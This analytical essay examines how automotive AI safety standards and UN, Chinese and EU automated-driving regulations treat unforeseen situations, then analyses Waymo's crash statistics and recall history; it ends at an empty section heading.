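An assurance argument can show that a system is not ready if its writers are willing to leave parts of it unsupported. The one Feakins and colleagues built for steering with a language model did so because they marked several branches as incomplete, including the one on safety monitoring.

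A manufacturer with a launch date has less reason to be so candid. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on evaluating the argument but, as with UL 4600, the value of that evaluation depends largely on whether the assessor is independent and competent enough to reject the argument.

### Related documents and the 2026 revision

ISO/PAS 8800 draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in all industries. The report classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing safety standards cover the technology. Class I is technology for which the existing standards are sufficient, which ISO equates with AI that developers can handle under ISO 26262 alone. A network that recognises roads or pedestrians would not fall into Class I, because nobody can specify its task completely.

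ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these classes explicitly. Its guidance applies whenever developers assign safety requirements to AI, whether the AI performs the function itself or acts as a safety mechanism. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification that looks like a successor to the report, with guidance in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2*.

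ISO/TS 5083 deals specifically with automated driving systems (ADS). *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the title of the specification's Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". ISO describes this annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800, so a robotaxi developer would use the two documents together.

ISO is already replacing the 2024 edition. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned an earlier proposal for a two-part specification. On 7 October, it registered two projects for a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for specific methods, such as machine learning, and this could address some of the criticism about language models.

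A separate DIN project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began on 2 June 2026 and will produce a technical report. Worked examples could help manufacturers see how much evidence others consider sufficient, if the examples include a component that must operate on open streets.

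## UN Regulation No. 185 and China's GB 44721

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 185 would require a safety case for any vehicle submitted for automated driving system (ADS) approval under it. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the text on 24 June 2026, along with the companion Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR No. 26). China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, five weeks later.

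Neither UN text requires manufacturers to eliminate unseen situations. However, the drafts contain a rule against causing collisions, with no exception for situations that nobody foresaw.

### Who has to comply, and from when

The two UN texts share a technical basis but belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. An authority in one country approves a vehicle type before it goes on sale, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. GTR No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls GTRs non-binding templates.

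According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of putting some or all of the text into national law, and to explain in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expect Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

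Under the United Nations notification, Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the starting date. GTR No. 26 has formally existed since the June vote, but it creates no duties for manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

Both texts cover every ADS, including those that need a person to take over on request. They apply to a pedestrian detector in a robotaxi but not to the same detector in a driver-assistance system.

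### Audits and arguments in place of fixed tests

Manufacturers have three main duties under the UN texts. They must run a regularly audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. They must write a safety case. They must also monitor vehicles on the road, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.

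In March 2026, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, reproduces the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley adds that GTR No. 26 sets no numerical performance requirements and prescribes no technology.

A fixed test suits a part that does the same job in every car, such as a brake. But a motorway system and a city robotaxi have different operational design domains (ODDs), and a test that represents one would be of little use for assessing the other. Manufacturers still have to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is enough.

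A safety case can also work both in Europe, where authorities approve vehicles before sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

But it gives a lot of power to whichever authority approves the vehicle first. Two authorities could easily disagree about whether a manufacturer has looked hard enough for unknown scenarios, whereas they should get the same answer when they measure a braking distance. When Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competencies also applies to countries that receive an approved vehicle, the United Kingdom replied that it applies only to the authority granting the approval. A lenient decision in one country could therefore put a car on the roads of many others.

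### Nominal, critical and failure situations

The UN rules on driving behaviour cover nominal, critical and failure situations. The EU already used these categories in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose original definitions are roughly as follows:

| Category | Meaning in the EU regulation | Example for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Reasonably foreseeable, non-critical situations within the ODD | A pedestrian waits at a crossing |
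| Critical | Edge cases and operational insufficiencies that lead to emergency operation | A pedestrian steps out while low sun blinds the camera |
| Failure | Failures of the ADS or other vehicle components | The front radar stops working |

The EU's definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. None of the EU's three scenario categories is reserved for situations that the developers never imagined, so such a situation counts as critical if it calls for emergency braking.

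The EU's categories differ from those in ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them. After a crash, a regulator can apply the EU's categories without first finding out what the developers knew, although their knowledge becomes relevant again when the authority examines the safety case.

### What a manufacturer has to foresee

The safety case has to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and authorities audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers them. The rules do not specify how probable a situation must be to count as foreseeable, or how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's association, complains about this in its comments on the January draft of GTR No. 26 and warns of an "infinite test space".

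A probability threshold would not help much. A manufacturer cannot estimate how often something happens if nobody there has thought of it, and even a very rare event, such as meeting an escaped cow in a city, can be foreseeable.

The UN text lists some situations explicitly, which settles whether they are foreseeable. In May 2026 the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of other road users should include animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether a wider definition would oblige cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed a decision on the definition, but with animal behaviours already in the annex, a manufacturer could hardly argue that an animal on the road was unforeseeable.

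The general standard is freedom from unreasonable risk, which allows some residual risk, so a situation that nobody foresaw does not in itself breach the rules. A manufacturer would breach its duties if it failed to look for situations that a reasonable search would have found, or failed to monitor its vehicles and learn from what happened.

The January draft, as the Alliance quotes it, makes a collision harder to excuse by requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Read literally, a car that drives into an unfamiliar obstacle it could have avoided breaches this rule, however thorough the developers' search was. The Alliance considers this unachievable because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer a rule based on unreasonable risk.

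Some of these objections are weaker than they look, since a car that has no room to stop for someone who jumps in front of it has not necessarily caused the collision. The draft acknowledges that causation is complex. But if a perception network misses an object that was visible for five seconds, it is difficult to blame anything else for the collision. The strict wording also has an advantage over ISO 21448, which protects specific road users only in known scenarios, because a manufacturer gains nothing under the collision rule by remaining ignorant of a scenario.

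### The competent and careful driver

An ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This excludes comparisons with drunk or distracted drivers, but it leaves open how to measure the safety of a competent and careful one. The Alliance objects that the draft defines neither the baseline nor how to demonstrate equivalence.

The UN has written guidance to help with such questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says it explains the requirements without adding obligations, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027. A proposed passage, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They could compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly or combine several approaches, with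 no approach presumed better.

The choice can change the result. Suppose an obstacle becomes visible 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A modelled good driver who reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 30 metres to stop, and so hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard stops in about 17 metres, short of the obstacle.

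Now suppose the obstacle is unlike anything in the training data, and the ADS recognises it only at 15 metres. The ADS hits it at about 20 km/h. This is still better than the model driver because the ADS reacts quickly, so the comparison does not reveal its poor recognition.

An assessment of behaviour might give a different result. If there were signs of trouble ahead, such as people waving from the pavement, a careful driver might already have slowed to 30 km/h and could then stop in about 15 metres. Unseen situations often come with such clues, and people are good at using them. A reference driver who differs from the machine only in reaction time and braking lacks this ability.

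### Leaving the operational design domain

Manufacturers must describe the ODD by place, road type, weather, lighting and other traffic. What happens if the vehicle leaves the ODD depends partly on whether the system relies on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to drive.

A system with a fallback user starts handing over control. If the handover fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a state with lower remaining risk, such as a stop. Canada has proposed listing stops in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking space as examples. A system without a fallback user must reach such a condition by itself.

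The January draft requires the ADS to check continuously that the fallback user is awake and correctly seated. Uber's operator in Tempe, who was watching television, might have passed both checks. During the handover, the system must also establish that the user is "suitably engaged", taking into account where they are looking.

Several details are unsettled. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stating explicitly that the vehicle must fall back to a mitigated risk condition when too little time remains for a handover. A United Kingdom paper listed questions about deactivating the system after such a stop, and about what a vehicle without a fallback user should record after leaving its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both the proposal and the UK paper.

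All these procedures start only when the ADS detects that it has left its ODD, and this is easier to detect in heavy snow than on an unfamiliar road layout.

### An inflatable castle on a city street

Suppose a robotaxi's ODD covers city streets at up to 50 km/h, with wind and light rain. A gust lifts an inflatable castle out of a garden and drops it across the road. No training image shows one, and no developer listed it as a possible obstacle. The ODD conditions are still met, so the robotaxi cannot treat the castle as an ODD exit.

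The draft requires the robotaxi to detect and respond to objects that matter to its driving. If its lidar detects a large surface across the lane, braking is enough, even if the robotaxi can't identify the castle. If a collision is unavoidable, the robotaxi must try to reduce its severity.

After a collision, the draft requires the vehicle to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath would have broken this rule. The Alliance points out that in many parts of the United States help may take a long time to arrive. Waiting in the road has its own dangers, but a child might be inside or under the castle, and the robotaxi cannot reliably rule this out.

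The vehicle's data storage system records safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer then decides whether it must report the event. The draft's thresholds for individual reports include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. If the robotaxi pushes into the castle and a child needs treatment, the manufacturer must report it. If the robotaxi stops ten centimetres short, the event is just as informative but may fall below both thresholds, in which case the manufacturer has to find it through its own monitoring.

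The manufacturer next investigates the cause and adds what it learns to its hazard analysis. Suppose the network classified the castle's soft, moving wall as exhaust vapour and ignored it. A remedy that covers tents, tarpaulins and other large, soft objects would be better than one that only adds photographs of inflatable castles. The engineers would have to test the broader remedy on objects they had kept out of the new training data.

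According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN paper on AI in vehicles, retraining creates a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before the manufacturer distributes it under UN Regulation No. 156, the regulation on software updates. The original failure to foresee the castle may have been excusable. The manufacturer would no longer have that excuse if it never acted on the first event and another robotaxi from the same fleet hit a castle a year later as a result.

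Other manufacturers may not know about the event. A UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios holds its first meeting on 17 December 2026. If it succeeds, a situation that one company did not foresee could become foreseeable for all manufacturers.

### End-to-end driving

Engineers can correct a fault like this more easily if they can find out why the car did not respond to the castle. This is particularly difficult with end-to-end driving, where one learned model does the whole task.

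Japan raised the subject in the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026. Its paper credits end-to-end systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. It also lists three concerns: people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposed identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, then amending the rules if necessary.

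The concern about reproducibility can apply even to a deterministic model. If a car stored its speed and the time of braking but not its camera images, investigators could not repeat the model's decision.

Japan then consulted governments and industry, who commented on explainability, unknown scenarios, training data and retraining, the existing rules, and broader issues such as technology neutrality. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 applies to end-to-end systems, that it should not treat them as a special case, and that explainability and root cause analysis are important. Japan now wants to start the second step, which could lead to amendments or only to revised guidance.

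There are good reasons not to write separate rules for end-to-end systems. A car that hits a pedestrian poses the same danger to the public whether it uses one network or many. Separate rules would also need a definition of "end-to-end", and a manufacturer might avoid them by adding a small conventional module.

But the UN approach depends heavily on learning from events, and how much engineers can learn depends on the software's design. After the Tempe crash, Uber could see from the software's record of each classification and prediction which rules to rewrite. An end-to-end model may produce no such intermediate record. Its engineers can retrain it on similar scenes and check whether it behaves better. This can confirm that a correction works in the scenes they tried, but it doesn't explain what was wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one set of rules and require broader testing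 of a correction when nobody can explain the original error.

In October, the Netherlands proposed adding a different requirement, an AI management system. Authorities would audit how a manufacturer handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results, alongside its existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The proposal is meant to avoid both AI-specific product tests and the re-approval of model updates.

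If a manufacturer updates its software every week, an authority that examined every version would have to review 52 a year, and would probably do it badly. Auditing the manufacturer's process once is more realistic, but a sound process can still produce a bad network. The manufacturer would still check every version, but the authority might learn of a mistake only from reports after the update had reached the whole fleet. A possible compromise is to exempt small updates and require the authority's consent when the manufacturer retrains a component that controls braking or steering.

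### China's standard and the EU's regulation

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft of GTR No. 26, with "additional and more detailed provisions". The regulation, GB 44721:2026, applies to cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 systems, which rely on a fallback user, or Level 4 systems, which do not.

| | Legal force | Dates | Systems covered |
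|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation No. 185 | Binding, once adopted, on countries that apply it | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Level 3 and above |
| GTR No. 26 | Template for national law | Established in June 2026 | Level 3 and above |
| GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory in China | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | August 2022, amended in March 2026 | Fully automated vehicles |

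The Chinese standard is more specific about how a vehicle must stop than the UN texts, under which the manufacturer defines the response in its safety case. Under GB 44721, if the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and aim for a safe stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. It must switch on its hazard lights and let the user intervene, and nobody can reactivate the system until the powertrain is restarted. Level 4 vehicles follow similar rules.

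A detailed rule for stopping helps in unseen situations because it applies whatever the cause of the trouble. It prevents a manufacturer from making a halt in the fast lane of a motorway the vehicle's normal response. But a manoeuvre that is usually safe can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, as when the robotaxi moved to the roadside with a pedestrian underneath it. The Chinese standard does not require a vehicle to pull over in such a case, because the manoeuvre must also minimise safety risks, but it relies on the vehicle to detect that the case is an exception.

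The EU's regulation has the same general structure as the UN's, with a safety management system and reporting from vehicles in use. Its original text also gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion, though manufacturers can use other measures. Supporting this figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. The figure gives assessors a common reference point, but a new manufacturer would need indirect evidence to show that its vehicles meet it.

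Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 into its own approval system soon after its adoption.

### Fixed tests or safety cases?

UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane keeping, shows what a prescriptive requirement can achieve. In its original version, the system must avoid a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than:

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

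Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² closes a distance of v² / (2 × 6) before it matches the other car's speed. Dividing that distance by v gives the first term, and the second term adds 0.35 seconds for delay. If the speeds differ by 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Any laboratory can check this threshold, and every manufacturer knows what it must achieve.

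The Alliance wants more requirements of this kind, partly because American law requires vehicle standards to be objective. It argues that rules about a company's processes do not establish a minimum level of safety, and that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft. It also notes that the draft leaves unclear whether the "independent" reviewer of a safety case may work for the manufacturer. The United Kingdom has found parts of Regulation No. 185 untidy, including requirements with no matching provision for assessing them.

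These criticisms are serious, but fixed tests have a limitation that better drafting cannot remove. Once a regulator publishes a test, manufacturers can stage it, simulate it and add it to their training data. The test then measures how well a system handles a familiar situation. A car could pass many such tests and still fail to respond to an object absent from its training data, such as an inflatable castle.

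The AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. In a safety case, manufacturers must explain how they looked for unknown scenarios and what protects people from any they missed. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) supports the UN rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

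The two approaches are compatible. Fixed tests can set a minimum for situations that regulators can describe, such as a car cutting in, and the safety case can cover the rest. Authorities can also keep some tests secret. GTR No. 26 lets them run their own confirmatory tests, and the Alliance complains that the draft does not define the scenarios precisely. This vagueness is useful for testing unseen situations, because manufacturers cannot train a system for specific tests they do not know about.

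However, secret tests can expose only fairly large weaknesses. If an authority stages 20 unusual scenarios, a system that fails one in ten such scenarios has a 12 per cent chance of passing them all, and a system that fails one in a hundred has an 82 per cent chance.

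## Waymo's robotaxis: crash record and recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, where they meet situations that no authority has staged in a test. Nobody could have eliminated every unknown hazardous scenario (area 3 of ISO 21448) before those cars went into service. Waymo's crash statistics measure the fleet's overall harm, and its recalls show which situations the software handled badly.

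### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
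| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93. The advantage is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These counts include every crash regardless of fault, so they do not show how often another driver ran into the robotaxi.

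The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, but a collision between a robotaxi and a human driver involves only one from Waymo's fleet. They then weight the human rates to match where the robotaxis drive.

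This weighting can reverse the comparison. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their city average is 3. For a robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the weighted human benchmark is 5. A fleet with a rate of 4 would look worse than human drivers against the city average but better against the weighted benchmark. The weighted benchmark is fairer because it accounts for the fleet driving more of its miles where crashes are more common.

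Waymo also raises the benchmark for any reported injury to account for the roughly 32 per cent of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent, which would not change the conclusion.

Other choices in the comparison matter more to a regulator. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. It does not adjust for time of day, and the five areas get little or no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026.

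Waymo partly answers the objection about weak human drivers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its fleet had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models, although that group can also include careless drivers.

### Confidence intervals and deaths

Waymo calculates its 95 per cent confidence intervals with exact methods for rare events. The published figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. For 3 observed events, the exact Poisson interval for the underlying average runs from 0.62 to 8.77, which is 85 to 99 per cent below the expected 58. For crashes with any reported injury, about 183 compared with 1,024 expected, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent.

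The intervals are much wider for a single city. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 15 per cent chance of none.

These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark or differences between software versions. Waymo pools the miles of every release. Recent releases make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, but a new version could be considerably worse for weeks without changing the average much.

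Waymo does not compare death rates because it considers its mileage too small. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation. Waymo recorded about 3 serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones, so the fleet has had at most about 3 fatal crashes, leaving aside any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over the same distance at the American rate that RAND used. The published count of serious crashes therefore cannot rule out a death rate as high as that of human drivers, although the large reduction in serious injuries makes it unlikely.

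Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. The simulations cannot reveal deaths from mistakes that only software makes, because the reconstructed crashes all involved human drivers.

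### Objects in the road: a pickup, a pole and gates

A recall in the United States can be completed without returning the car to a workshop. Waymo owns its fleet and often installs a correction before it files the recall report with the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo writes these reports itself, and the vehicle count in each one includes every car with the affected software, even if few of them showed the fault.

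On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, with the pickup at an angle behind it and partly in the next lane. A robotaxi approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the vehicle towing it.

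Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", and few engineers would have listed this one in advance. But a rare situation can cause more than one collision, as it did here, because every robotaxi near the pickup had the same software and could make the same mistake. Waymo updated all 444 cars by 12 January 2024, and none of its later recalls described here involves a towed vehicle. A rule to keep clear of any large object ahead, whatever its predicted path, might have covered this case even if no one had foreseen it.

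In May 2024, another robotaxi in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
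- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Poles are very familiar obstacles, so only the combination was unusual. Waymo corrected the software and the map for 672 cars within 16 days of the collision.

Waymo's cars also hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuries. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven of these collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 affected cars. Waymo had identified the weakness before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024, and kept the fleet running while it worked on improvements. The scenario was in ISO's area 2, known and hazardous.

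Waymo finished installing the final update on 26 December 2024 and said the likelihood of further collisions was significantly reduced. The last reported collision happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the update across its fleet, so it is weak evidence that the update doesn't work.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software contained this rule, along with features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. A robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the way and drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the school bus violations to the interaction between the new prediction method and the features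 to avoid blocking.

In the Atlanta incident that led to NHTSA's investigation, the robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side. NHTSA notes that the robotaxi passed the extended crossing arm near children getting off.

The situation was familiar, and the old software had not behaved this way. Nobody at Waymo had foreseen how a change in one part of the software would affect a rule in another. Lists of road scenarios are poor protection against this kind of error. It is better to repeat every old test on every new version, and a test with a stopped school bus needs to run long enough for the car to start moving again.

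Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA about five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, and Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

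The query is not a finding of a defect. Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that the correction was incomplete or that there was more than one cause. The majority is weak evidence about the rate, because the period before the fix lasted about two months and the period after it was much longer.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

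Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority among hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote assistants to help more. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

The fix did not prevent eight more events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 10 November, a robotaxi tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo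 pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and suspended its freeway service in other states too.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall, which covers 4,488 cars and still has no final remedy. It is hard to tell whether the June update made any difference, because Waymo does not publish a crash comparison or a rate of closed-lane events for freeways.

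Such failures can be strongly correlated. At least 15 of the 24 closed-lane events happened on three days. Every robotaxi that passes the same confusing row of cones can misread it.

### Floods, dark traffic lights and police signals

In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could not have solved this problem, because the car had already detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by excluding more places and weather conditions where a fast road might flood. This restriction depends on forecasts and maps, so it could still miss a flood from a burst water main on a dry day. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told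 Waymo to describe the final remedy, which was still in development, in an amended report.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Slotkin (2026) explains in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay in favour of driverless cars, that Waymo's software correctly treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation first. The requests arrived faster than the team could answer them, and robotaxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day without any crashes or injuries.

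Dark traffic lights and power cuts are known situations, but the weakness appeared only when many cars needed help at once. For example, if the cars sent 60 requests a minute and the team could answer 40, then after ten minutes 200 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take five minutes to reach an operator. A precaution that works well for one uncertain car can therefore stop part of a fleet. More staff would help, as would letting the team confirm the outage once for all the cars.

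The most recent problem involves police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a robotaxi followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Human drivers know that an instruction to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November 2026, about two weeks before filing the recall, which also covers 4,488 cars. It is too early to know whether the update works.

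### How much of the record was new?

The recall reports do not reveal what was in Waymo's training data or on its internal lists of scenarios. In all six reports described above, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty or marked it as not reported. The classification below is therefore a judgement about what a competent team should have known before it released the software:

| Situation | Known or unknown before release | Has the fix held? |
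|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle | Unknown | Apparently |
| Pole in an alley | Pole known, combination probably unknown | Apparently |
| Gates and chains | Known | Fewer collisions, according to Waymo |
| Stopped school buses | Known, but not the software interaction | Apparently not |
| City-wide power cut | Dark signals known, backlog probably unknown | Unclear |
| Flooded fast road | Known | Interim restriction only |
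| Closed freeway lanes | Known | No |
| Police hand signals | Known, though perhaps not with a blocked view | Too early to tell |

Only the towed pickup could reasonably be called novel, and even that was a new arrangement of familiar things. Any licensed driver knows the rules for school buses, closed lanes and police signals, and nobody needs a rule to avoid gates, poles and deep water.

The same is true of the most serious single event that US investigators are examining. In January 2026, a robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. NHTSA recorded minor injuries. Waymo says its fleet regularly encounters pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars.

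Several of these failures happened because the software ranked its goals wrongly. It prioritized not blocking a bus over waiting for it, and sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. Unfamiliar inputs may have contributed to the freeway failures, but better recognition alone would not have corrected the ranking. As in Tempe, the rules for responding to what the sensors detected mattered as much as the detection itself.

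### Incidents that nobody reported

This record may still understate how often robotaxis mishandle new situations, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, including those with minor damage, but passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so it is left out of the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's monitoring found the first violation caused by the August 2025 release, but outsiders documented many of the others. In an email to Waymo, an NHTSA official cited 19 incidents recorded by Austin's school district (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

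School districts, road crews and police officers have good reasons to complain when a robotaxi breaks a rule, but no comparable witness exists when a car misreads a strange object and happens not to hit it. If a fleet broke familiar rules 40 times and mishandled novel situations 200 times, and people reported half of the first kind but only 2 per cent of the second, the record would contain 20 rule violations and 4 novel cases, even though the novel cases were five times as common.

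Nobody knows what share of errors is reported. Crash statistics put a limit on how much harm the unreported errors could have caused so far, since an injury is much harder to miss than a wrong manoeuvre, but they don't limit the number of near misses. With incomplete reporting, a fix for a rare problem can also appear to work simply because the situation has not come up again in front of a witness.

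### The 2026 rulemaking

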